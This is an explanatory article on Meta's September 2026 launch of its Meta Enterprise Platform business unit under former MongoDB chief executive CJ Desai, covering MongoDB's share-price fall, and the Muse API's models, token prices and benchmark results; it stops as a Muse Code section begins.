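# Meta Enterprise Platform and the appointment of CJ Desai

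## What Meta announced on September 28, 2026

Meta Enterprise Platform is the business unit of Meta Platforms that sells artificial intelligence to other companies and to software developers. Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, started the unit on September 28, 2026, and announced the same day that Chirantan "CJ" Desai, then chief executive of the database company MongoDB, would run it. The unit opened with four products Meta already had: a personal assistant (the Muse agent), a customer-service chatbot (Meta Business Agent), a programming tool (Muse Code) and the Muse API, which connects other companies' software to Meta's AI models.

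### Meta before the announcement

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which ended on September 30. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of that, about 98%, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), a Chinese translation of the October 21 earnings call on the financial news site Eastmoney. (The translation is abridged and partly machine-made, so its figures are more reliable than its wording.) Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, took in $443 million. Meta's apps brought in another $1.1 billion from sources other than advertising, chiefly subscriptions and the messages that companies pay to send on WhatsApp. That revenue grew 59% in a year but was still less than 2% of the total.

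Many businesses deal with Meta, but mostly as buyers of ads or owners of a free page. Meta had tried to widen that relationship before. The Decoder reported that Meta had set up a Business AI group under Clara Shih, formerly head of AI at the software company Salesforce, to bring its AI to companies of all sizes. Meta's main models then were the Llama family, which anyone could download, and outsiders had downloaded them more than 600 million times.

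Meta's current product line came out of a reorganization in mid-2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, put the company's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labeling company Scale AI, Meta's first chief AI officer. Fortune (2025) obtained the internal memo on the reorganization. The division combined the existing research and product teams with a new lab to work on the next generation of models. "Superintelligence" is the industry's term for AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. Zuckerberg's slogan for it was "personal superintelligence for everyone," which was aimed at individuals, and Meta's emphasis on companies came later.

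A language model, or model, is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue the text it receives, so it can answer questions, summarize documents or write code. It processes text in tokens, which are units often shorter than a word. Training is the process of teaching the model, and it is a very large expense that comes before the first customer. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, and it costs the provider a little each time. Providers commonly charge by the token for both input and output.

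An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. A hotel chain's software could send every guest complaint to a model over an API and get back a label such as "billing" or "noise," without anyone typing into a chat window. In an AI agent, the model plans a task, acts using tools such as a browser, an email account or a booking system, and checks the result before taking the next step. The model runs once to label a complaint but may run dozens of times to rebook the guest, so an agent uses far more tokens and inference than a chatbot that only answers.

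Meta's releases came quickly in 2026:

- **April:** Muse Spark, the first of the Muse language models. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 followed over the next months.
- **June 3:** Meta Business Agent.
- **August 5:** Muse Code, in beta, meaning a test version open to users.
- **Early September:** Muse Spark 1.3.
- **September 8:** the Muse agent.

Zuckerberg's list of recent releases also included two open-weight models, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, which outsiders can download and run on their own machines. But the products Meta picked for its new unit run on Meta's computers, where Meta can charge for them.

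### The announcement

Zuckerberg announced the news in posts on X and on Threads, Meta's own short-message network. "Today we are starting the next major pillar of our business," he wrote, as quoted in *“Next major pillar”: Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform* (Dina, 2026). In its newsroom post, Meta (2026) said the purpose was to help businesses use AI to grow. The word "pillar" described an ambition, since the unit was only hours old and Meta had just one sizable source of income.

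According to Zuckerberg, the unit will offer Meta's full technology stack to businesses and developers, beginning with four products. The stack has data centers at the bottom, models above them and agents on top.

The Muse agent, the best known of the four, carries out errands for its user. *Meta taps MongoDB CEO Desai to drive enterprise AI push* (Varghese and Singh, 2026) lists shopping, booking travel, sending emails and making payments. Meta Business Agent answers questions from a company's customers in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and can recommend things to buy. Muse Code writes and changes software for programmers, and can split a large job among several helper agents. The Muse API gives developers paid access to the models so they can build their own products on them.

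Three of these are finished agents, and the fourth is the model layer beneath them. None of them is bare computing power, the bottom layer, which cloud companies such as Amazon rent out. "Full stack" therefore seems to mean that Meta owns every layer but sells only the upper ones.

Zuckerberg also said he thought Meta could win this business because of its models, its "leading agents," the scale of its infrastructure and its long experience with businesses, a combination he said few rivals could match (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches enterprise AI platform to drive business opportunities*). Desai made much the same case on LinkedIn, writing that Meta has "a rare advantage in this transition" and pointing to the millions of advertisers and hundreds of millions of businesses it already serves.

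Of these claims, the one about infrastructure is the easiest to accept. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone, mostly for servers, data centers and networks.

The models were good, though by Meta's own account they were not yet its best. Deutscher (2026), in *Meta hires MongoDB CEO CJ Desai to lead new enterprise AI business*, noted that Muse Spark 1.3 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, a test of office-type knowledge work, and on five coding tests. But the industry uses "frontier model" for the most capable current systems, and the first Meta model Zuckerberg called one, Muse Wonder, did not reach the public until mid-October, about two weeks after he announced the unit.

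As for "leading agents," the Muse agent was 20 days old on September 28. It had climbed the app-store charts rapidly, and Varghese and Singh cite analysts who thought it might be the biggest American app launch since ChatGPT in 2022. This success was with consumers. An app that people like for shopping may or may not suit a company that has to decide which staff can use it, what it can read and who is responsible for its mistakes.

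Meta has worked with businesses for years. The Decoder reported, in an article on the earlier Business AI group, that 200 million companies use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp each month to communicate. That figure includes airlines as well as bakeries that answer customers on WhatsApp. Only the advertisers, who number in the millions, regularly pay Meta, and in a large company the people who buy advertising are usually not the people who choose software. This matters a good deal for Muse Code and the Muse API, because a company's engineers have no particular reason to choose Meta's tools just because the company has an Instagram account. It hardly matters for Meta Business Agent, since these businesses already have their customers in Meta's apps.

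Desai is chief enterprise platform officer, a post Meta created for him. He reports directly to Zuckerberg, which puts the unit at the top level of the company rather than inside the advertising business or the AI labs. He joined after less than a year at MongoDB, and before that held senior jobs at the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare and the business-software company ServiceNow. He had spent years selling to corporate technology departments.

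Varghese and Singh describe Desai's task as turning Meta's AI stack into products and services that companies can deploy in their own businesses. Desai predicted that over the coming years AI will "fundamentally redefine" how organizations innovate, serve customers and run their operations. Hutchinson attributes that sentence to Zuckerberg, but *扎克伯格：Meta启动新业务支柱，向企业提供完整AI技术栈*, a fuller account by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributes it to Desai. Desai also said that Meta had built security and privacy into its enterprise products from the start. Corporate buyers will probably test that claim more than any other, because so much of Meta's business relies on personal data.

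### What Meta left out

Deutscher remarked that Meta had shared few details. That day's coverage includes no price for the unit's offer as a whole, no date when companies could sign up, no named customer, and no figures for the unit's staff or expected revenue.

These gaps matter most for the Muse agent. On September 28, customers could already get the Muse API, Muse Code and Meta Business Agent without the new unit. But Meta had designed the Muse agent for one person with one set of accounts. An employer would want a single contract covering many employees, an administrator who can add and remove them, and rules about which company files the agent may open. Meta said the Muse agent was part of its offer to businesses but did not describe a version with these features.

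The announcement created an organization and appointed CJ Desai to lead it. The four products already existed, and Reuters had covered one of them in June in *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (Paul, 2026). In September, Desai became the one executive responsible for all four, reporting to Zuckerberg and working solely on corporate customers.

### What Meta has said since

Meta gave its first substantial new details on the October 21 earnings call, though they were more about strategy than terms of sale. Zuckerberg told analysts that training is a large fixed cost and that a company with top models should take on as much profitable inference work as it can. He said this was why Meta had launched the unit under Desai. The unit would sell API access, Muse Code and "other" enterprise services, which he did not specify. He also said that Muse Wonder and the stronger models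 after it would be available to outside customers as well as Meta's own apps. This supplied part of what the September pitch had left out, since companies choosing a model tend to compare the best one each supplier will sell them.

Zuckerberg was a little more definite about the Muse agent. Most people will use it for free, and merchants will pay Meta a commission on the purchases it brings them. Business owners who want the agent's help in expanding, and companies that need it at work, will pay for subscriptions, but he gave neither a price nor a starting date for these. He had reason to go slowly. The agent was expensive to run, and Meta had not yet launched it worldwide. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had already set up accounts by then.

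The call also gave some idea of how the four products might fit together. Zuckerberg wants billions of Muse agents that can work with one another on behalf of people and businesses, and 东方财富网 summarizes the long-term goal as a network joining personal agents to company agents. For example, a customer's Muse agent might ask a shop's Meta Business Agent whether a coat is in stock, and then buy it. If that network comes about, Meta would provide the agents on both sides of the sale, which a company that only sells models could not do. The network is still a plan, and it depends on a great many shops and customers using the agents.

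He said it was hard to predict how fast either the Muse network or the enterprise unit would grow. He argued only that, with several outlets for the same models, at least one would probably do better than expected. According to the site's summary of the call, Meta's AI businesses may begin to add revenue in 2027, with large-scale sales taking longer. The quarter under discussion ended two days after the unit began, so its results could not show how fast the unit would grow.

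A day later, *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind* (Estrada, 2026) identified that customer as corporate America and described Meta as betting that its models, agents and business tools could get it into that market. As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have published a price list for the unit, named a customer or sales partner, or set a date for a company edition of the Muse agent. Ten weeks after the announcement is still early for a new business whose head came from outside, and large corporate contracts often take longer than that to negotiate. Meta will report in early 2027 on the fourth quarter, the unit's first full quarter.

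## CJ Desai and the change of leadership at MongoDB

CJ Desai came to Meta after more than 25 years in the technology industry, mostly at companies that sell to other businesses. A report on his 2025 move to MongoDB, carried by the American radio station WDEZ, mentions early senior posts at Oracle, Symantec and EMC. Oracle sells databases and business software, Symantec sold security software, and EMC made storage equipment for corporate data centers.

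### ServiceNow and Cloudflare

Desai made his name at ServiceNow, where he spent nearly eight years. The company sells subscription software that large organizations use to handle internal requests. When an employee requests a laptop or a password reset, the software sends the request to the right team, collects any approvals and keeps a record until someone closes the job. Whiting (2026) reports in *MongoDB CEO Desai Leaves For New Position At Meta* that Desai finished as president and chief operating officer, in charge of day-to-day operations, a post he held in 2023 and 2024.

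ServiceNow's annual revenue grew from $1.5 billion to $10 billion while Desai was there, according to *MongoDB names CJ Desai CEO*, a note from the technology analyst firm Constellation Research. He can claim only a share of that growth, since he was never ServiceNow's chief executive. But he saw how a supplier expands from a few departments of a big company to most of them, and how the customer's technology staff ask for administrators, permissions, approvals and logs as it does. An employer would want much the same things before giving the Muse agent to its staff.

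Desai resigned from the company in 2024 after an internal investigation into a hire. Constellation Research attributes the resignation to a violation of company policy. By the end of 2025, two other listed companies had hired him for senior jobs, one of them as chief executive.

Before joining MongoDB, Desai spent just over a year as president of product and engineering at Cloudflare. Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of servers that sit between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and delivering pages faster. Programmers can also run their own software on that network. Of his earlier jobs, this one probably has the most in common with selling the Muse API, because the customer is often a single developer with a credit card, the product runs on the supplier's machines, and an outage at the supplier quickly affects everyone who built on it.

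On October 30, 2025, Cloudflare announced that Desai would leave on November 7 to become chief executive of "another notable, publicly-traded company," as quoted in PYMNTS's *MongoDB Names Cloudflare Executive CJ Desai as President and CEO*. On November 3, MongoDB announced that it was the company.

### Eleven months at MongoDB

MongoDB makes a database, the software in which an application keeps its records. Traditional databases put records into tables with fixed columns. MongoDB stores each record as a document, and different documents can have different fields, which is convenient for programmers who keep changing their applications. Customers can pay MongoDB to run the database for them in the cloud through a service called Atlas, or run it themselves with a product called Enterprise Advanced.

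MongoDB (2025) announced on November 3 that Desai would take over as president and chief executive a week later. He succeeded Dev Ittycheria, who was retiring from full-time work after 11 years but would stay on the board and advise Desai. MongoDB's revenue grew from $35 million when Ittycheria arrived in September 2014 to $2.3 billion by the time he left, when it had more than 59,900 customers, according to The Stack's *MongoDB CEO Dev Ittycheria resigns after a rip-roaring 11-year run*. He had also taken the company public in 2017.

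Investors liked the choice of Desai, or at least did not object to it. MongoDB's shares rose 5% on the announcement, WDEZ reported, but the company also said that day that its quarterly results would beat its own forecast, which would have helped the shares regardless of the appointment.

MongoDB grew well under Desai, but its shares performed poorly. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, revenue reached $695.1 million against a target of $670.1 million, and Atlas passed $2 billion in annualized sales. Soon afterwards, the shares were down 18% for the year, according to The Stack's *MongoDB shares slump amid leadership churn*. Investors were selling software stocks generally because they worried about what AI would do to the companies, and MongoDB had given a cautious earnings forecast and said that AI was "not yet a material driver" of its results. The stock fell again on September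 1, after the last results of Desai's tenure, even though revenue had grown 30% in a year and beaten expectations (Wheatley, 2026, *MongoDB delivers stellar earnings and revenue beat, but its stock tanks anyway*).

Over about a year, MongoDB also lost its chief executive, its heads of finance, information technology and marketing, and other senior executives, some of them before Desai arrived. The company had therefore already replaced much of its senior team when Desai left.

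Eleven months is too short to say much about Desai as a chief executive. Much of the growth in that period must have come from products and customers he inherited from Ittycheria. But the job gave him experience of a business that started with free software for programmers and learned to charge companies for it. Meta is attempting something similar. It gave away its Llama models for years before it began charging for Muse.

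### The job at Meta

Desai's new job is smaller in some respects, since he used to run a whole company with thousands of employees and about $3 billion in yearly revenue, and now runs one unit of Meta under Mark Zuckerberg. But the expectations are much larger, because a business the size of MongoDB would add only a little over 1% to Meta's sales at their current rate. Desai would have to make the unit many times bigger than MongoDB for it to become the "pillar" Zuckerberg described.

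His initial goal is to get more companies and developers to use the Muse agent, Deutscher reported, and the sales effort also includes Muse Code and Meta Business Agent. The Muse agent is an awkward place to start because Meta built it for consumers.

Desai will also depend heavily on colleagues. At Cloudflare, he led the engineers who built the company's products, but Meta's Muse models come from Meta Superintelligence Labs, under chief AI officer Alexandr Wang. If a bank wants a model that is better at reading contracts, the improvement would presumably have to come from Wang's researchers, who also have to consider the needs of Meta's consumer apps.

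Something similar applies to Meta's older businesses. Meta Business Agent works inside messaging apps that have their own managers and priorities. Desai cites Meta's millions of advertisers as an advantage, but Meta's advertising staff largely manage those relationships, and they may not want to spend a client meeting on a coding tool. Reporting directly to Zuckerberg should help Desai, since Zuckerberg can settle such conflicts.

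### MongoDB brings back Ittycheria

Desai's resignation from MongoDB took effect immediately on the morning of Monday, September 28. He resigned on the eve of the company's scheduled Investor Day, according to StockStory's *Why MongoDB (MDB) Stock Is Nosediving* (2026). At an investor day, management presents its long-term plans to shareholders, so MongoDB lost its chief presenter with about a day's notice.

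The board made Ittycheria interim president and chief executive the same morning. Chairman Tom Killalea said he had remained "an involved and active executive board member" since stepping down, and Ittycheria said he knew the company, its people and its customers "extremely well." MongoDB also hired a search firm to find a permanent chief executive and repeated the financial forecasts it had issued on September 1, Whiting reported. By repeating them, the company was telling investors that Desai had not left because of an undisclosed problem in its accounts.

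Ittycheria has done more than a caretaker would. In November, MongoDB bought Firebolt for $164 million. The startup's software analyzes large amounts of data very quickly, and MongoDB wants to let customers analyze the live data in their applications without first copying it to a separate system. The next chief executive will inherit that decision. MongoDB was still looking for one as of December 2, according to EconoTimes' *MongoDB Stock Falls 12% Premarket Despite Earnings Beat and Higher Forecast* (2026).

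### The share price

Reported figures for the fall in MongoDB's shares on September 28 differ mainly because they come from different times of day. StockStory gives a drop of 22.3% before the market opened. At 9:50 a.m., 20 minutes into regular trading, the shares were down about 21%, or $85, to around $325, which implies a price of roughly $410 before the news. *Meta taps MongoDB CEO Desai to drive enterprise AI push* gives an 18% drop from later that morning. The largest figure, 27%, is the day's low, which Dina took from Business Insider.

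The shares closed down between 18% and 19%. Deutscher, writing minutes after trading ended, put the loss at more than 18%. The next morning, *MongoDB stürzt massiv nach CEO-Wechsel zu Meta ab* (2026), from the German financial news site wallstreetONLINE, put it at nearly 19%. The shares therefore ended the day at about $333, some way above their low.

That is a lot of value to lose over one executive, particularly one whose appointment had added only 5%. The brokerage Piper Sandler also thought the fall was "overdone." It called the departure disappointing but said MongoDB was still in a good strategic position. StockStory disagreed, arguing that until a permanent leader had shown that customers and strategy were holding up, shareholders had to allow for the risk that MongoDB's plans would go wrong. The two views are partly about different things, since Piper Sandler was judging the business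 and StockStory was describing how uncertainty affects the price people will pay for it.

Piper Sandler's view of the business has looked right so far. MongoDB reported on December 1 that revenue for the quarter ending October 31 was $781.7 million, up 24% from a year earlier and about $20 million more than analysts expected. It made a profit of $60.9 million, after a loss of about $2 million in the same quarter of 2025. It also raised its full-year revenue forecast to at least $3.055 billion, above the top of the range it had reaffirmed when Desai left.

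The shares still fell, by more than 9% in late trading that day and by 12% before the market opened the next morning. In *MongoDB beats expectations but its stock tanks on slower growth rate*, Wheatley (2026) attributed the fall this time to slower growth, down from 30% the quarter before. Atlas kept growing at 29%. The slowdown was sharpest in Enterprise Advanced and related revenue, where growth dropped from 36% to 10%. These sales tend to be uneven because a supplier often has to record a large part of a multiyear license as soon as the customer signs.

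The slowdown is hard to blame on Desai's departure, since he was in charge for about two-thirds of the quarter. If losing him has hurt MongoDB's sales, the damage is more likely to appear in the quarter ending in January 2027, for which the company forecasts revenue of $814 million to $819 million.

After the December results, the shares were down 20% for the year, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was up just over 8%. Investors who bought on September 28 because they thought the shares had fallen too far have seen little benefit. But software stocks were already weak before Desai resigned, and MongoDB's growth has slowed since, so the share price alone cannot show whether investors overreacted to his departure.

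## Muse API and the models behind it

The Muse API, called the Meta Model API on Meta's developer site, is the simplest of the four products Desai took over. Other companies' programs use it to call Meta's models, and Meta bills those companies by the token. Their users may never learn that they are using a Meta model.

### One request, step by step

A developer opens an account and creates an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to bill. The key is a "bearer token," meaning anyone who has it can spend the owner's money, so Meta advises developers to store it outside their code. Every request includes the key, the name of a model and a prompt, and may also include a list of tools the model can use.

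The API uses existing request formats, two designed by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, and offers the same models and token prices in each. A team that already uses one of those suppliers can try a Muse model by changing the address, the key and the model name. Adopting competitors' formats is sensible for a latecomer, but it also makes it just as easy for customers to leave Meta.

Tools make the API useful for agents. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (De Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who wants to know what to pack for three days in Reykjavik. The developer's program offers the model two tools, a web search that Meta runs on its own servers and a small function within the program that turns a weather description and a number of days into a packing list. The developer gives the model the function's name, a sentence about its purpose and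 the inputs it needs.

The model can look up the forecast with the web search, but it cannot run the packing function itself. Instead, it returns a function call with the function's name, the inputs (say, "cold with rain" and 3) and an ID. The developer's program runs the function and sends the list back under the same ID. The program repeats this until a reply contains only text, which is the answer for the traveler.

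A customer-service agent works the same way, with an order database and a refund system instead of the packing list. The model can reach the refund system only through the business's own code, so that code is the natural place for a rule such as "no refund above $100 without a person's approval."

A programmer whose adapter for the API is published on the OCaml language's package site checked Meta's documentation in August and noted that developers could not force the model to use a tool. A bank that wants every answer about a balance to come from its database would have to check that the model had called the database. Developers also could not switch off reasoning, the intermediate text that the model produces before its answer, but could only set how much of it the model should produce.

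Meta bills reasoning tokens as output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. Each reply comes with a count of the tokens used, including reasoning tokens, so customers can calculate the cost of each request. Web searches cost an extra $2.50 per 1,000, according to eesel's *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing*.

### The models on sale

Meta sells three main language models through the API. Muse Ember, the smallest, came out on November 9, 2026, and is for the short, repetitive steps in an agent's work, such as sorting requests or pulling figures out of a document. Muse Spark 1.3, the middle model, came out on September 2, and Muse Wonder, the largest, came out on October 12. All three accept text, images, video and audio but produce only text.

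Prices per million tokens are as follows:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember, prompts up to 200,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.004 | $0.50 |
| Muse Ember, longer prompts | $0.30 | $0.012 | $1.50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, contributor tier | $0.10 | $0.002 | $0.20 |
| Muse Wonder | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |

The Ember figures come from EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026), the Spark figures from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, and the Wonder figures from *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-tracking site ModelIndex. Meta has not raised the price of Spark since July, when version 1.1 cost $1.25 and $4.25. The software directory TrustList still gave those prices for Spark 1.3 in its November listing, *Muse Ember* (2026).

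"Cached input" is text that the customer has sent before, such as a long set of instructions at the start of every prompt. Meta can reuse its earlier processing of that text, and it passes on much of the saving.

The contributor tier offers the same Spark model as the standard tier for 92% less on input and 95% less on output. In return, customers let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's answers. Meta also limits them to 100 requests a minute, compared with 3,000 on the standard tier, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*. The contributor tier suits a developer testing an idea on invented data, but a hospital or law firm could hardly accept the training condition for real records.

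Each of the language models has a context window of about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, which is the most it can handle in one request. Ember charges a higher rate for requests above 200,000 tokens, and that rate applies to the whole request, not just the part above that threshold. A prompt of 190,000 tokens costs 1.9 cents, while one of 250,000 costs 7.5 cents. Splitting the longer document in two would be cheaper, if the task allows it.

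Meta also sells two specialized models. Muse Image makes and edits pictures for one cent each, and Muse Voice Transcribe turns speech into text as a person talks, for $0.18 an hour, according to Meta's developer site.

The API began in July as a "public preview" for developers in the United States. By September, Meta had opened it to more countries but still called it a preview. The catalog site LLM Reference also called it a preview in November, in *Meta Model API* (2026), and Meta does not appear to have announced an end to the preview since. Suppliers can usually change a preview more freely than a finished product, so cautious companies may wait. LLM Reference also found no batch price, a discount for work that does not need an immediate answer.

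Customers can also buy access to Meta's models through other companies. TrustList reports that Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud now offer Ember, Spark and Wonder. Netlify announced in *Meta Models Now Available in AI Gateway* that developers who build websites on its platform can use Spark and Wonder without a Meta key. The option to buy through a cloud provider may matter more to large companies than any feature of the API, because many of them already have a contract with one and would rather add to it than sign a new one with Meta.

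### What a day's work costs

Suppose a retailer uses a model to draft replies to customer emails, sending 10,000 requests a day, each with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. That is 30 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens a day. On Muse Spark 1.3, the input costs 30 × $1.25 = $37.50 and the output costs 5 × $4.25 = $21.25, for a total of $58.75 a day, or about $1.68 per million tokens.

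The same sum for other models gives a very wide range:

| Model | Input and output price | Cost per day | Average per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3, contributor tier | $0.10 / $0.20 | $4.00 | $0.11 |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 / $0.50 | $5.50 | $0.16 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $5.50 | $0.16 |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $5.50 | $0.16 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 / $4.25 | $58.75 | $1.68 |
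| Muse Wonder | $4.00 / $20.00 | $220.00 | $6.29 |

The prices for Luna and Haiku are from EconoTimes, and Haiku's applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, describes Wonder's price as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If that is right, either model would also cost the retailer about $220 a day.

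Weiss (2026) reported in Fortune that Mark Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" in July, and Meta delivered it. Output from Spark 1.1 cost $4.25 per million tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But by November, Meta's largest and smallest models on the API had about the same token prices as their closest rivals. The exception is the contributor tier, which gives customers a discount in exchange for their data.

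The worked example omits several factors that could change the real bill. It assumes that the 500 output tokens include any reasoning. If Spark produced 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each 500-token answer, the daily cost would rise from $58.75 to $143.75. One web search per request would add $25 a day. If 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens were identical instructions in every request and Meta billed them all at the cached rate, the original $58.75 would fall to $36.75.

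The number of tokens used also differs from model to model. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting programs to many models, reported Meta's internal finding that Spark 1.3 needed about 25% fewer tokens than Spark 1.2. Since the price per token stayed the same, customers whose work resembles Meta's tests would pay about a quarter less, a saving that a list of token prices would not show.

### How well the models perform

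Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that runs the same tests on many companies' models, avoids this problem by measuring the cost of a finished task. Its Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), which announced Ember, used the firm's results from November 9, with each model set to its highest level of reasoning. Ember scored 35.8 points at an estimated 13.6 cents a task. Haiku 5.5 scored slightly higher, at 36.2 points, but cost 41.1 cents a task, while Luna scored 27.8 points and cost 15.2 cents.

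Ember therefore scored almost the same as Haiku at a third of the cost. The two have the same list price for shorter prompts, so Haiku presumably used far more tokens. This is probably the best evidence in Meta's favor for a company choosing a small model. Meta chose which rivals to put on its chart, but an outside firm produced the scores.

TrustList notes that Meta's own page gives Spark 1.3 a score of 37 on the same index, just one point above Ember, and in the retailer's case Spark would cost more than ten times as much. Some customers may still have good reason to pay for Spark, because a general index can hide a big difference on a particular job. But a company starting now would do well to try Ember first and move up only if its own tests show a clear gain.

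Results on individual tests are more uneven. In Meta's September comparison on AutomationBench, which tests complete business workflows, Claude Opus 5 scored 50.3, Spark 1.3 scored 49.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to their models. In November, Meta reported that Ember completed 37.8% of tasks at the first attempt on a newer version of the test, against 20.2% for Luna and 13.9% for Haiku, which are also small models. Because the versions differ, these results are a poor guide to how Ember compares with Spark.

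Haiku did better on FrontierCode, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to add to a real project, scoring 34.9 to Ember's 27.2. On OSWorld, which tests how well a model operates ordinary desktop programs, Ember scored 69.5 with partial credit but only 33.8 when the whole task had to be right. An employer would usually care more about the lower score, since a person still has to fix an expense report that is only partly correct.

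Meta also published praise from companies that had tested Ember early. Box, which stores and manages business documents, found that the model could compare a contract with a company's negotiating rules clause by clause and reach the right overall risk rating. The technology chief of Cloudflare, Desai's former employer, said Ember was "up to 30% faster at the tail" than a similar model, meaning on the slowest requests. EconoTimes points out that Meta gave no further details of the test. These statements show that serious companies have tried the model, but Meta would not have published negative ones.

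Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two versions of the model. The stronger one, Muse Wonder Full, is available only to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's coding agent, while companies that build on the API get the ordinary Muse Wonder. This difference is easy to miss because some of Meta's best results are for Muse Wonder Full.

Meta compared five models on 14 tests in October. Wonder Full came first on six, according to Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026), an AI-written French summary. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Wonder Full scored 79.0, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.2 and GPT-6 Astra 74.1. The ordinary Wonder scored highest on MemoryBench, with 85.6. MemoryBench measures whether a model can recall the right facts from earlier conversations, which would help an agent that deals with the same client for months. But on ProgramBench, a programming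 test, Wonder scored 50.0 and Opus 5.5 scored 70.5, at about the same price per token.

These are Meta's own figures, and they exclude anything rivals have released since October 12. They suggest that Wonder is among the leading models but not the best overall. A company building an assistant with a long memory has a reason to test it, while a software company would probably start with Opus 5.5.

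Llama 4, Meta's main model of 2025, got mixed reviews, and Meta's handling of its launch ended in what VentureBeat called "admissions of gaming benchmarks." With Wonder, Meta tried to address suspicion about its benchmark scores by plotting each model's score on the kinds of tasks emphasized in training against its score on other tasks. Wonder Full did better on the other tasks than the trend for Spark 1.3 would have predicted. This is the right comparison to make, but Meta chose both sets of tasks, so an outside test on fresh problems would be more convincing.

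### From Llama to Muse, and partway back

Starting in early 2023, Meta gave away its Llama models by publishing their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model without sending Meta data or money, so Llama attracted a large following but earned Meta very little revenue directly.

Muse Spark broke with that policy. Meta launched it in April 2026 without releasing the weights, and only selected partners could use the model through an API. Fortune (2026) remarked that this made it more closed than rivals' paid models, which any developer could sign up to use. Meta said at the time that it hoped to open later versions. Three months later, it gave American developers access with Spark 1.1.

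Meta has since partly returned to open weights and now has two open-weight Muse models. The smaller, Muse Glimmer, came out in August and has 30 billion parameters (another name for the weights). According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer*, 28 billion of them handle text and 2 billion handle images. A model of that size needs about 60 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter, or about 15 if heavily compressed, so it can run on one good workstation. Meta promotes it for agents that manage a person's calendar, messages and files, which many people would rather keep on their own machine.

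Glimmer makes less sense as a hosted service. The lowest hosted price on December 2 was $0.25 for input and $1.10 for output, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B API Pricing & Speed* (2026). At that rate, the retailer's emails would cost $13 a day, more than twice as much as with Ember. Glimmer's context window is also much shorter, at about 131,000 tokens.

The larger model, Muse Spark Open, is a more serious offer to companies. Meta released it on October 15, three days after Wonder. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the version of Spark that Meta was selling in August. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token, so it runs much faster than its total size would suggest. The computer still has to hold all 816 billion in memory.

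The hardware is therefore a real obstacle. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model can run on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Together they have about a terabyte, or little more than one byte per parameter, so the model must be compressed to fit. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) cites Apple's report that four Macs produce just over 36 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one programmer, but running day and night, the four Macs would produce about 3.1 million tokens a day, and the retailer needs 5 million. Handling several requests at once would raise the total, but a company with that much work would more likely use data-center servers.

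Saving money is therefore seldom a good reason to run Spark Open in-house. The retailer would pay Meta about $21,000 a year for Spark 1.3, which would cover little of the cost of servers and the engineers to maintain them. Control is a better reason. A defense contractor could run the model on a network with no outside connection. A company could train it further on its own documents with PyTorch's tools, and no supplier could withdraw the model or change how it behaves. Companies that want some of this control without running their own hardware can rent Spark Open from hosting firms such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten.

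The license for Muse Spark Open needs a careful look because Meta says its "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free, which implies that others will need to pay or get permission. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the release as a conditional return to openness, which seems fair. Meta was already selling Spark 1.3 and Wonder when it gave Spark 1.2 away, and *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that it wants to keep Wonder proprietary. Companies that insist on running their own copy can get a good Muse model, but only an older one for now.

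## Muse Code

Meta released the beta of its coding agent, Muse Code, in August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026) named the two rivals Meta had to catch, Anthropic with Claude Code and OpenAI with Codex.

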